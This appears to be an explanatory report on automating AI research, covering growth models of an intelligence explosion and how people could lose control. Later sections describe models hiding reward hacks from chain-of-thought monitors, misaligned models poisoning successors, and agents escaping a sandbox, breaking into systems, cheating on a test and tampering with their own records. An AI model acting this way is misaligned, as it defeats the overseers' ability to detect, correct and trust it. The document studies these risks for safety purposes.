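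More recent evidence from AI companies broadly fits the pattern in the older experiments. METR found that AI sped up Anthropic's research while people were still better at part of the job. On TasteVal, by contrast, the model beat the recruited experts. If the pattern holds there, giving those experts the final say over the model would worsen the results. To find out, researchers would have to compare the experts, the model, and the two together on the same tasks.

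### The dispute over research taste

If people have a lasting advantage, it is most likely in research taste. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published on Hyperdimensional in early 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball identifies generating interesting hypotheses and research agendas as one of AI models' main weaknesses. A brilliant researcher may spend months refining an idea, winning over colleagues and persuading managers to provide compute. Ball writes that models don't tend to have insights of that kind. Allocating compute also involves internal politics, because people have to settle disagreements about strategy, and Ball expects this to be much harder to automate than coding.

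Taste is also hard to train. A program can score a piece of code in seconds, but it may take years to find out whether a new research direction was worth pursuing. Nobody learns how the rejected directions would have turned out, so a model has few reliable examples to learn from.

Anthropic suggests that taste may still be another skill that AI lacks for a while and then acquires. Models once couldn't explain why a joke was funny or solve riddles that depend on language, and later they could. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because people can judge thousands of joke explanations in a day but not thousands of research agendas. Anthropic's next-step test and TasteVal are better evidence, but they cover small decisions made after someone else has chosen the problem.

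Anthropic also argues that AI research may depend less on taste than people think. Ideas as important as the transformer, the neural network design behind today's leading models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Ball imagines a laboratory where 800 of the 1,000 technical staff look for gains within existing methods and 200 explore new ones. AI could take over much of the work of the 800 and give each of the 200 a large team of automated assistants. A small number of people might then still contribute a great deal.

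AI researchers disagree about how much research would gain from better judgement. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five current and former employees of leading AI companies to imagine a company with 30 AI copies of each worker, all thinking 30 times as fast as a person. One interviewee said that many people already choose experiments well, and that random variation in the results limits how much better anyone could get. Another thought that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, so choosing better could bring large gains. Another suggestion was that AI could read the entire research literature, which no person can do.

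Five interviewees, found through the interviewers' own contacts, can't settle the question, but their answers help show what is at stake. If there is little room to improve on good human judgement, people lose their advantage once AI matches it. If a few experiments produce most of the value, even a slight advantage in choosing them is worth a great deal. A company would then have equally good reasons to keep its best researchers and to train AI to replace them.

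The evidence so far favours Anthropic's view for small decisions within a project. There is too little evidence to favour either side on choosing the project itself. People may keep an advantage in choosing projects for years, but no known obstacle guarantees that they will keep it permanently.

### The obsolescence regime

Cotra calls the end point of this process the "obsolescence regime". In the Guardian article *Five ways AI might destroy the world* (Steve Rose, 2023), Cotra described it as a time when people would prefer AI to a human for every task because AI is cheaper, faster and potentially more capable. Anyone who relied on people alone would be unable to compete with rivals that used AI, whether they were a company with human decision-makers or an army with human strategists.

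Competition is one reason people could enter the regime even if no one wants the overall result. Each company might prefer that all of them keep people in charge, yet still hand over its own decisions for fear that the others will do so first. Toner and colleagues expect the same pressure in AI research, where companies are likely to automate as fast as they can even if they dislike the loss of human understanding.

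In 2026 Cotra described three thresholds on the way there, using the test of what would happen if people were taken out of the work:

- **Adequacy:** AI can make some progress without people, however slowly.
- **Parity:** removing the AI would slow progress more than removing the people.
- **Supremacy:** removing the people would speed progress up.

Human researchers can still add value at parity, because they may remain better than AI at important parts of the job. They stop adding value only at supremacy, when involving them takes more time and money than their contribution is worth. Cotra's definition of full automation falls between the two. It requires that progress at the leading company would slow by less than 25% if the company dismissed all its technical staff.

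Writing on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra thought AI research had probably not reached adequacy, because agents working alone would probably get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. But Cotra wouldn't have been very surprised if AI had already reached it, and expected it to do so within a couple of years. Parity might take another couple of years. Supremacy might then take only one more, because AI at parity would add the equivalent of millions of researchers. These are one forecaster's guesses, and the timing of supremacy depends heavily on how much the extra labour would speed up research. Adequacy would also be hard to notice, since no company would hand its research to agents that could barely manage it.

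Even if AI surpassed people at AI research, it would still depend on them for chips, electricity and repairs. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a discussion with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra says AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years. Lee is more doubtful that AI will ever manage without people. Cotra also describes an intermediate stage in which AI has all the necessary knowledge but still needs people for physical labour, which it directs.

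### The roles left inside a laboratory

Even if AI did all the research, people could still set its aims, validate its results and authorise the most important decisions.

Anthropic describes how responsibility for setting goals grows over a career. A new employee might have to fix a broken export button, a more experienced one might investigate why a network slows down under heavy load, and the most senior people decide what a team should build next quarter. That last decision combines a prediction about which project will succeed with a choice about what the company is trying to achieve. AI may become better at the prediction, but the choice depends on what the company's leaders want and are prepared to answer for. They could still lose much of their influence over that choice if AI systems drew up all the options and the leaders only picked one.

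Validation means checking whether a result is true and whether it matters. People can hold back tests the agents have never seen, or check whether a method works on larger models, which is where the weak-to-strong result fell short. AI is taking over some of this work too. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether models can reproduce published results from the original code and data, AI systems scored about 20% in 2024 and almost perfectly fifteen months later. People still have to judge whether an experiment measured the right thing, which is harder.

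To answer that question, researchers have to understand the research, and that understanding is difficult to keep when agents do most of the work. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". There may also be too much work to inspect. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, an employee of a frontier AI company said he had used AI to generate about a thousand training environments, in which models practise tasks and receive rewards. That was far more than he could have made himself, and checking each one properly would take a long time.

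People can also keep the authority to start a large training run, give agents access to more machines or release a model. They can do this without being better researchers than the AI, but they need evidence that doesn't all come from the system they are judging, enough time to consider it, and the power to refuse. Without these, their approval slows the research without making it much safer.

Researchers have so far gained the knowledge these roles require by doing the junior work that agents are now taking over. A laboratory that wants people to keep these roles will have to train them another way, perhaps by giving them research that an agent could finish sooner.

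## How fast AI could improve itself without people

Once AI systems do all the research, the number of people a company can hire no longer limits how fast the research goes. The pace then depends on whether each improvement in AI makes the next one take less time or more. Economists have long asked the same question about technology in general, and most forecasts of an intelligence explosion use a model from economics.

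### The growth model

In the version that Chan and colleagues use, A stands for the quality of AI software and E for the amount of research labour. A rises when AI systems become more capable, or when they need less compute to do the same work. It grows according to

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left-hand side is how much A grows per unit of time. On the right, λ (lambda) sets how much extra researchers add to progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress. If it is lower, doubling them adds less, because some duplicate one another's work. β (beta) sets how quickly ideas become harder to find. The larger β is, the more labour it takes to keep A growing at the same percentage rate.

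In most industries, E grows only as fast as companies hire. After full automation, the researchers are copies of an AI system, so better software means more research labour. If A doubles because the system needs half as much compute to run, the same chips can run twice as many copies. E is then proportional to A, and the formula becomes

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)

where c is a constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

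growth rate = c × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate of A rises as A rises. If they are equal, A grows at a steady percentage rate, and if β is larger, the growth rate falls as A rises. Researchers usually express the comparison as a ratio, r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort, so progress keeps speeding up when r is above 1.

The step from E to A is easiest to defend when A measures efficiency. When A measures capability, the step assumes that a system twice as capable is worth twice as many researchers, which Chan and colleagues call potentially questionable. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would have little effect on the world. The assumption could also undervalue capability, because one brilliant researcher may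 achieve what any number of mediocre ones cannot.

### Speeding up or fading out

Chan and colleagues work through a case with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which gives an r of about 1.4. These values are averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by reward). Since λ − β is 0.39, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.

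For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, the time in which software progress has recently halved the compute needed to train a model to a given level. The pace becomes ten times faster after about 8.5 doublings. Nine doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, AI would make a year's worth of progress, at today's pace, in about five weeks.

When r is below 1, the same formula implies that each doubling takes longer than the one before. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute makes up about two-thirds of the input to AI research. They argue that if compute stays fixed while labour grows, r should be cut to a third of its value. In the worked case, that lowers λ to about 0.47 and r to about 0.46, so each doubling takes roughly 46% longer than the last.

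| Doubling of A | r about 1.4: length of this doubling | r about 1.4: total time | r about 0.46: length of this doubling | r about 0.46: total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 2nd | 3.4 months | 8 months | 6.6 months | 11 months |
| 3rd | 2.6 months | 11 months | 9.6 months | 21 months |
| 5th | 1.5 months | 14 months | 20 months | 4.6 years |
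| 9th | 2 weeks | 17 months | 7.6 years | 23 years |

The speed also depends on λ itself. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes the standard model, in which λ is at most 1 because researchers get in one another's way. With λ at 1 and r unchanged, the tenfold increase would take about 23 months instead of 17.

If the fast case continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 19 months. That can't happen, and Chan and colleagues expect r to fall below 1 eventually, as AI approaches physical and computational limits. Nobody knows how far away those limits are. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that efficiency could still improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten after full automation. Nine doublings multiply A by 512, which is less than three factors of ten.

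Both cases in the table start at today's pace, but full automation would also add a great deal of labour at once, so even the slow case could begin with a burst of progress. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can produce about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes). At roughly 500,000 tokens for a researcher's working day, that is equivalent to 20 million researchers, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower. This is why Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, expect much faster progress soon after full automation and treat further acceleration as a separate question. If r is below 1, there would be no runaway process, but several years of progress could still happen in a short time.

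### How well anyone knows r

Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but they are very uncertain. For language models, the 90% interval runs from 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09) and reinforcement learning (0.38 to 2.71) extend both above and below 1, so they allow for either explosive or fading progress.

Even these intervals may be too narrow, because they don't account for errors in the data or the model. Ho and Whitfill estimated research labour from the number of published papers, which misses work in neighbouring fields. For example, the residual connections used in language models owe much to computer vision. They also had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume the rate was constant.

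Replacing paper counts with OpenAI's staff numbers and spending on compute gave a less explosive result. Software efficiency grew by about 1.1 a year on a logarithmic scale, while the weighted total of labour and compute grew by about 1.15. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an r of about 0.96, even before the correction for fixed compute. This measure is also flawed, because it omits research done elsewhere that benefits OpenAI. If that outside effort grew more slowly than OpenAI's, the true r would be higher.

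Compute grew quickly throughout the period the data cover, so some gains that look like better software may have depended on larger training runs. The transformer, for example, brings large gains at high training compute and small ones at low compute. Estimates from such a period would overstate r for a company with fixed compute. But most estimates leave out improvements made after pre-training, and including them would raise r.

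Economists developed the model for research that grows by a few per cent a year. Applying it to a workforce that grows a hundredfold within months or years extends it far beyond anything they have observed. The historical evidence makes an explosion plausible, but it gives little reason to trust the 17-month figure.

### Chips for experiments

Agents can produce hypotheses much faster than a company can test them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 and final training runs used 10%.

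The most important open question in this debate is whether more labour can make up for a shortage of chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied this using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. They fitted two models and got conflicting results. In the baseline model, labour can replace compute well enough that an intelligence explosion remains possible. The other model assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, and in that case extra labour can't replace the missing compute. Chan and colleagues conclude that if experiments do have to grow in this way, software progress alone can't cause an explosion.

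Better algorithms let experiments run on less computing power, but they do the same for the largest training runs, so companies can train bigger models and the experiments have to grow too. Researchers already use very small models to predict how larger ones will perform. AI might learn to do this more accurately, which could reduce the need for large experiments, but nobody knows whether such predictions would hold for new kinds of algorithm.

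Progress might be very fast even with a severe shortage of compute. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a formula in which labour and compute are poor substitutes. Under that formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers with no extra chips would still make software progress about 30 times faster, which is a year's worth in less than two weeks. Progress would then stop accelerating but continue at that speed.

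### Data and feedback from the world

Chan and colleagues predict that by 2028 the supply of internet text will be growing too slowly to support even the current rate of AI progress. People may also struggle to write useful training examples for systems that surpass them.

Automatic checks get around this in mathematics and programming. They also suit AI research unusually well, because an agent can change some code, train a small model and measure the result. But in biology, checking an answer may require a slow and expensive laboratory experiment.

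A shortage of data might therefore affect what AI becomes good at more than how fast it improves. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the wider economy. The feedback loop needs only narrow capabilities, so AI could keep getting better at optimising AI while improving much more slowly at running a business or treating a patient. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than a general acceleration, though they note that a narrow system might discover a more efficient way of learning that extends its gains to other fields.

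### Tasks that resist automation

By Amdahl's law, a few tasks that AI can't do could limit overall progress. Chan and colleagues respond with a theoretical result by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on Chan's paper. It shows that automating both software and hardware research quickly enough can in principle produce explosive growth, even if bottlenecks remain at every stage. It doesn't show that automation will be quick enough, and there is no good evidence about which tasks will take longest to automate.

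In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), Lambert agrees that AI has become central to building AI, but expects friction to keep progress closer to a straight line than to an exponential curve. One reason is that agents are good at improving a single score, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert also says that over 90% of the challenge in post-training is getting the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things.

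Adding more agents also brings smaller and smaller gains. A researcher may get a lot out of three or four agents, but few people could think of useful work for 300 every day. Because copies of one model tend to have similar ideas, the hundredth may add little to what the first ten tried. Lambert also expects people within companies to keep competing for compute worth billions of dollars.

Some of these frictions would disappear if people left the process. Agents could assign work to other agents, and leaders could let an AI system divide up the compute, though that might be unwise. The similarity between copies is a stronger objection because it would remain after full automation. It would mean that 20 million copies could do the work of far fewer than 20 million researchers.

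In March 2026, Lambert expected a large step forward that year but no takeoff. METR's November finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled is consistent with a large step, but also with the start of a longer acceleration.

### The time it takes to train a model

In the worked case, the ninth doubling takes two weeks, but training a frontier AI model can take three months or more. Ord argues that most models of an intelligence explosion do not account for this problem because they treat progress as continuous, whereas AI improves in steps. A company has to build a better system before that system can help build the next one.

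Ord calls the length of one such step the generation time. For A to grow towards infinity by a certain date, infinitely many generations would have to fit before that date. They would fit if each generation took half as long as the one before, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 2. Shrinking times aren't always enough, though, since the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … grows without limit. If generations can't get shorter than some minimum, even enormous gains in each one won't produce this kind of explosion.

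Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. Some improvements, such as changes to the software tools around a model, take seconds, but they would soon run out if the model itself stayed the same. Ord therefore finds it plausible that progress would speed up as machines replaced people, settle at a much faster but steady exponential rate, and finally level off.

Companies could shorten the wait by improving an existing model through post-training, or by using more efficient methods to reach the same level with less training. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much either could achieve.

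A steady rate could still be very fast. If each generation took a month and doubled A, AI would improve 4.5 times as fast as it does at today's doubling time of 4.5 months. Ord gives the example of a tenfold speed-up, which would bring a decade of progress every year without further acceleration. A minimum generation time is therefore a good argument against infinite growth but a much weaker one against a fast takeoff.

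### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could already speed up without any growth in staff or compute, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. This is possible without full automation, but only if the feedback loop is strong enough. In that loop, better models add to research effort, more effort leads to better algorithms, and better algorithms lead to better models.

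They assume that doubling research effort eventually doubles algorithmic efficiency, because both have roughly tripled each year. They estimate that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. To complete the loop, those 4.5 points would have to roughly double research effort again, or raise it by about 15% per point.

The actual gain seems to have been below this threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to programmers was still in doubt. If Anthropic's staff have since become four times as productive, as they reported in March 2026, the gain is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, in which case the gain was smaller still.

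But an average over 16 points may hide a recent rise, and they expect later points to be worth more than earlier ones. The gain that staff reported in polls roughly tripled between March and October. If that meant research effort had tripled, the rise would exceed 15% per point unless the models had gained about eight points or more in that time. The polls are too informal to show that the threshold has been crossed, and staff productivity is only part of research effort. Still, the polls make the 9% figure a poor guide to late 2026.

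Passing the threshold might also produce only a temporary spurt. If AI improves one part of training but not another, the unimproved part eventually takes up most of the resources. Some parts also have limited room to improve. For example, code that uses chips at 50% efficiency can at most double its efficiency.

### Cotra's calculation

Cotra works backwards from METR's result to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. The calculation has four steps:

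1. **Better software causes the whole speed-up.** If training compute, the other source of progress, grows no faster than before, software progress has to more than double for overall progress to double. If software supplied half of the earlier progress, for example, it would have to triple. Cotra's own estimate is 2.5 to 3 times, widened to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
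2. **Labour and experimental compute matter equally.** In the simple formula Cotra uses, software progress then rises with the square root of labour. Making it 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. **Ideas get harder to find.** Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so researchers need more and more help just to maintain the new pace.
4. **This has been going on for several months.** Cotra therefore raises the estimate to about ten times, and says it could be substantially higher or lower.

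Cotra compares a tenfold gain to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. That is more than a team of ten would usually give each researcher, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

The second step matters most. The same speed-up would take 8 to 27 times as much labour if labour counted for a third of research input, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, and 3 to 5 times as much if it counted for two-thirds.

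The result suggests that AI has already transformed the work of researchers at one company. Cotra writes that if the gains compound, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. But the result also implies that extra labour speeds up progress surprisingly little. By the square-root rule, a thousand times as much labour would at first make software progress only about 32 times as fast, and even that pace would slow as ideas became harder to find. Whether progress then sped up again would depend on r.

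### What researchers expect

Researchers took the possibility seriously before most of this evidence existed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey that asked about a version of Good's argument, in which AI does nearly all research and so speeds up technological progress. The median respondent gave the argument a 41–60% chance of being broadly correct, about the same as in surveys going back to 2016. But respondents typically gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people within two years of matching them at every task.

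*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, nine were in academia, and the rest were in other companies or nonprofits. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected AI to progress from coding assistant to collaborator to independent researcher, at which point, one professor said, "the human will become the bottleneck".

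The participants disagreed about what would happen next. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven mentioned compute as a constraint and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, and often thought the first would be harder to automate. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on release, half expected companies to keep AI that can do AI research internal, and only a fifth expected them to offer it to the public.

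Field and colleagues found that researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company staff have watched models overcome supposed limits and have seen results that outsiders haven't. But people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies, which have a commercial interest in making big promises. Academics said that colleagues might think them cranks for raising the subject. The split is therefore hard to interpret. The sample also can't show how common each view is, because Field's team invited 182 people and found ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations.

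Forecasts vary widely. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic estimated a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor without people. Chan and colleagues tentatively extend the recent trend in METR's time horizons and find that by mid-2028 AI could complete research projects lasting several months.

In an August 2025 METR study cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, who have excellent prediction records, gave an 8% chance. These forecasts are compatible with Clark's, because an AI system might be able to build its successor without progress becoming three times as fast. But they look low now that one company's rate of progress has roughly doubled in much less time.

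Experts at Toner and colleagues' workshop were divided over several pictures of automation, which depend on different answers to the questions in the growth model. People who expect an explosion think that r will stay above 1 and that labour can replace compute, while those who expect a fizzle doubt at least one of these claims. Those who expect an expanding pie, or a lasting bottleneck from Amdahl's law, doubt that AI will ever do all the work, as the model assumes it will. All of them can accept that AI has doubled the pace at one company while people still work there, so that result alone won't settle their disagreement.

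Experiments inside AI companies could provide more evidence. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of compute and comparing how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest also varying the amount of AI labour, which would cost less than varying the number of people. Their cheapest option is to survey research managers on how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

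## How people could lose control of the systems

A company that finds a fault in an AI model today can go back to an earlier version, retrain the model or pause its work. People lose control when those options stop working, either because nobody notices the fault in time or because the system can prevent the correction. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, calls the second case an unrecoverable alignment failure.

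Human researchers are the people most likely to notice that something looks wrong. Automating research doesn't by itself cause people to lose control of the systems, but it would remove those researchers just as the amount to check grew.

### More output than people can read

Lermen imagines a company with 10,000 agents, each producing about 1,000 tokens a second, or roughly a trillion tokens a day in total. A thousand researchers who did nothing but read, at 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week, would average about 100 million words a day. If a token counts as a word, they could read about one ten-thousandth of the output. If the number of agents then grows with the world's computing capacity, which has doubled every seven months since 2022, the share they could read falls to about a millionth within four years. The starting figure of a trillion tokens a day is reasonable, since Chan's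 team estimated that OpenAI's chips could produce ten times as many.

The comparison overstates the problem in one way, because nobody supervises research by reading all of it. The head of a large laboratory reads reports and asks questions, and most of what agents write is routine code or failed attempts. But a human laboratory has many scientists who trained in different places, check one another's work and can complain to the director. If agents did the research, an AI system would have to choose the one ten-thousandth of the work that people see. Lermen expects AI to compress the work into short summaries. People who read only those summaries would depend on AI systems to report the faults of AI systems. Lermen also describes a plan from Google DeepMind in which monitoring systems that use little compute pass doubtful cases to more capable ones.

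People would probably also read less carefully over time. Lermen cites research on other kinds of automation in which people stopped double-checking a machine after its first few results proved correct. False alarms have a similar effect. Even after a true alarm, people would still have to work out how to repair the fault.

Chan and colleagues warn that people may also become less able to judge what they do read. Someone who hasn't investigated a failed training run in two years will find it harder to judge an agent's explanation of the latest one, and so is more likely to accept it.

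Adding AI reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose four reviewers check each change, and each misses 10% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, one fault in 10,000 gets past all four. If they are copies of one model and miss the same faults, one in ten does. In both cases, the company's records show four approvals for the faulty change.

### How a flaw could pass to the next model

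AI models already write training code, filter data and grade answers for the models that follow them, and a flawed model could pass on its flaw through any of these jobs. For example, a model that overrates confident claims would give high marks to a successor that makes them. The successor would learn to sound confident, and might later grade the next model in the same way.

A flaw could also spread from one model to its successor through data that seem unrelated to the flaw. *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes research in which language models passed on traits, including misalignment, through sequences of numbers. This happened only when both models had started from the same initial network, so a company could avoid it by starting each successor from a new one. But a company trying to shorten the time between generations might instead keep improving an existing model through post-training,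 which would preserve the common origin.

A misaligned system might also deliberately "poison" its successors, as Chan and colleagues put it. It would first have to understand that its conduct affects later models. OpenAI reports that one of its internal models sometimes considered this effect during training. In some examples the model seemed to mean well, avoiding conduct that training might reinforce or asking the developers to exclude its output from training. A model with worse aims could use the same understanding to protect those aims.

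Even a small risk adds up over many generations. If each new model has a 2% chance of acquiring a flaw that nobody ever corrects, the chance that at least one model acquires one is about 18% over 10 generations (1 − 0.98^10) and about 64% over 50. At one generation a month, 50 generations would take just over four years. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports a similar calculation by Jack Clark, in which an alignment method that is 99.9% accurate falls to about 95% accuracy after 50 generations and about 60% after 500.

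Both calculations assume that the risk is the same for every generation, that each generation's result is independent of the others, and that later models never repair an inherited flaw. The table shows how much the answer changes under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Chance that the 10th model has a flaw | Chance that the 50th model has a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 2% risk per generation, independent, no repair | 18% | 64% |
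| The risk starts at 2% and falls by a tenth each generation | 12% | 18% |
| The risk starts at 2% and rises by a tenth each generation | 28% | Over 99% |
| 2% risk, but each generation has a 50% chance of repairing an inherited flaw | 4% | 4% |
| All generations use one method, which has a 2% chance of being flawed | 2% | 2% |

Independence is the least realistic of these assumptions, because successive models would share data, methods and reviewers. In the last row, this overlap lowers the total risk, since the method either works or it doesn't, and using it again adds no new risk. But the overlap also makes the 2% figure hard to trust. If the reviewers share the models' blind spot, they will report a low rate of flaws however many there are, so fifty clean reports will provide little more evidence than one.

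A flaw can also make flaws more likely in the next generation. For example, a model that reviews work slightly less carefully than its predecessor is more likely to miss a second flaw, which moves the process towards the third row. Effective repair would move it towards the fourth, where the number of generations hardly matters. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether anyone can still detect a flaw after it has been passed on.

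### Reading what a model writes to itself

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Another AI system can read this text for signs of misconduct. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that this can work far better than monitoring only a model's actions. They also found that a weaker model could monitor a stronger one, which people would need if they trusted their older systems more than their newer ones.

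Pachocki explains that the text can be informative because a model has no direct incentive to hide a bad plan there if training evaluates only the result, not the reasoning. Korbak (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, adds that the design of today's models forces them to write down their reasoning on hard tasks, which Korbak calls lucky. In the same paper, researchers from most of the leading companies jointly recommended more work on monitoring this reasoning, but acknowledged that some misconduct would still escape it.

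In September 2026 Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring was "progressively diminishing", although it had been the company's main bet for checking whether alignment works. He gave three causes:

- **Mixed text:** models now combine their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, so it is harder to leave the reasoning alone.
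- **Self-control:** models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- **Unwritten thought:** models can solve harder problems without writing anything down.

OpenAI earlier published research titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. But according to *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is much better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and at working without it. This control can also go unnoticed. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had more of it than any later model, but that nobody knew this at its release because the test didn't exist yet.

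Pachocki's account deserves weight because it is an awkward admission for the chief scientist of a company that depends on the method. He thinks the decline could be reversed. One idea is to train monitors that examine a network's internal activity as well as its text. He still expects doubts about monitoring to increasingly slow AI progress.

Developers can also damage the method through training. Google analysed how direct pressure on a model's written reasoning in a small training run affected reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended. Cheng quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Hacking-related terms in the reasoning fell by 61%, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training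 to 36.4% by the end.

If the 26% rise is a fair measure of how many shortcuts the model took, the number it took without mentioning them in its reasoning roughly quadrupled. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model's behavior was improving. In a similar run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the omissions. This was one small run and not part of any production model, so it can't show how often the problem occurs, but it shows that training on a model's reasoning can make cheating harder to see.

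Anthropic has accidentally trained on its models' written reasoning (chain of thought, or CoT) more than once, according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. This may teach models to disguise their reasoning, and later models could partly inherit the habit if the company starts their training with text from the affected models. The accidents do limited damage to Anthropic's own safety claims, which don't depend much on reading the chain of thought.

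Some results are more encouraging. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that monitoring stays effective when a task requires several steps of reasoning, and that one team trained models to admit to reward hacking, which cut undetected cases from 88% to 6%. But as a model gets more capable, fewer tasks force it to write out its reasoning. Full automation adds another danger. Some experimental designs let a model reason in numbers that people can't read, and Lermen notes that an automated researcher whose goal is efficiency might adopt one. People could forbid this if they noticed the change and understood that they would no longer be able to read the model's reasoning.

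### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a test environment. OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity skills, with weaker safeguards than it uses for customers. It had given tasks to about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Many of them found ways to communicate, got onto the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, obtaining a limited amount of private data. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents also tried to tamper with the records of their own work.

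No person told the agents to do this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that they were mainly trying to cheat on the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up. Many carried on for days after finding an answer because they wrongly believed that the scoring system would also check how they had found it.

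Some of the agents recognised that the activity was wrong and refused to join in. One had doubts and stopped, but continued when another agent told it to. Pachocki observes that the agents followed a rule against manipulating people while ignoring the spirit of other things they had learned. He considers this difficulty with generalisation central to alignment.

Human oversight failed too. An OpenAI team had seen warning signs in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp their significance. OpenAI had systems for monitoring its models' reasoning, but was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July.

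The first public accounts left the agents' motives unclear. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that people in the industry wanted to know how the system had rationalised its actions. OpenAI published its findings in late August, along with a separate investigation by METR and Redwood Research.

Scribner (2026) reports in *What "RSI" means* that some people in the industry blame such episodes on the companies rather than on any new power in the models. OpenAI's later tests are good evidence for that view. Under the instructions and software the company uses for ChatGPT, the models were over 100 times less likely to break into its infrastructure. Better precautions might well have prevented the incident. But precautions mattered so much only because the agents were willing and able to break the rules, and in a laboratory without human researchers, agents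 would maintain the precautions too.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Staff who receive one of the company's most serious alerts are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI eventually wants to fully automate shutdown in serious cases. Automation makes sense when agents act faster than people can, but it also leaves one more safety decision to a machine.

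### Accident and intent

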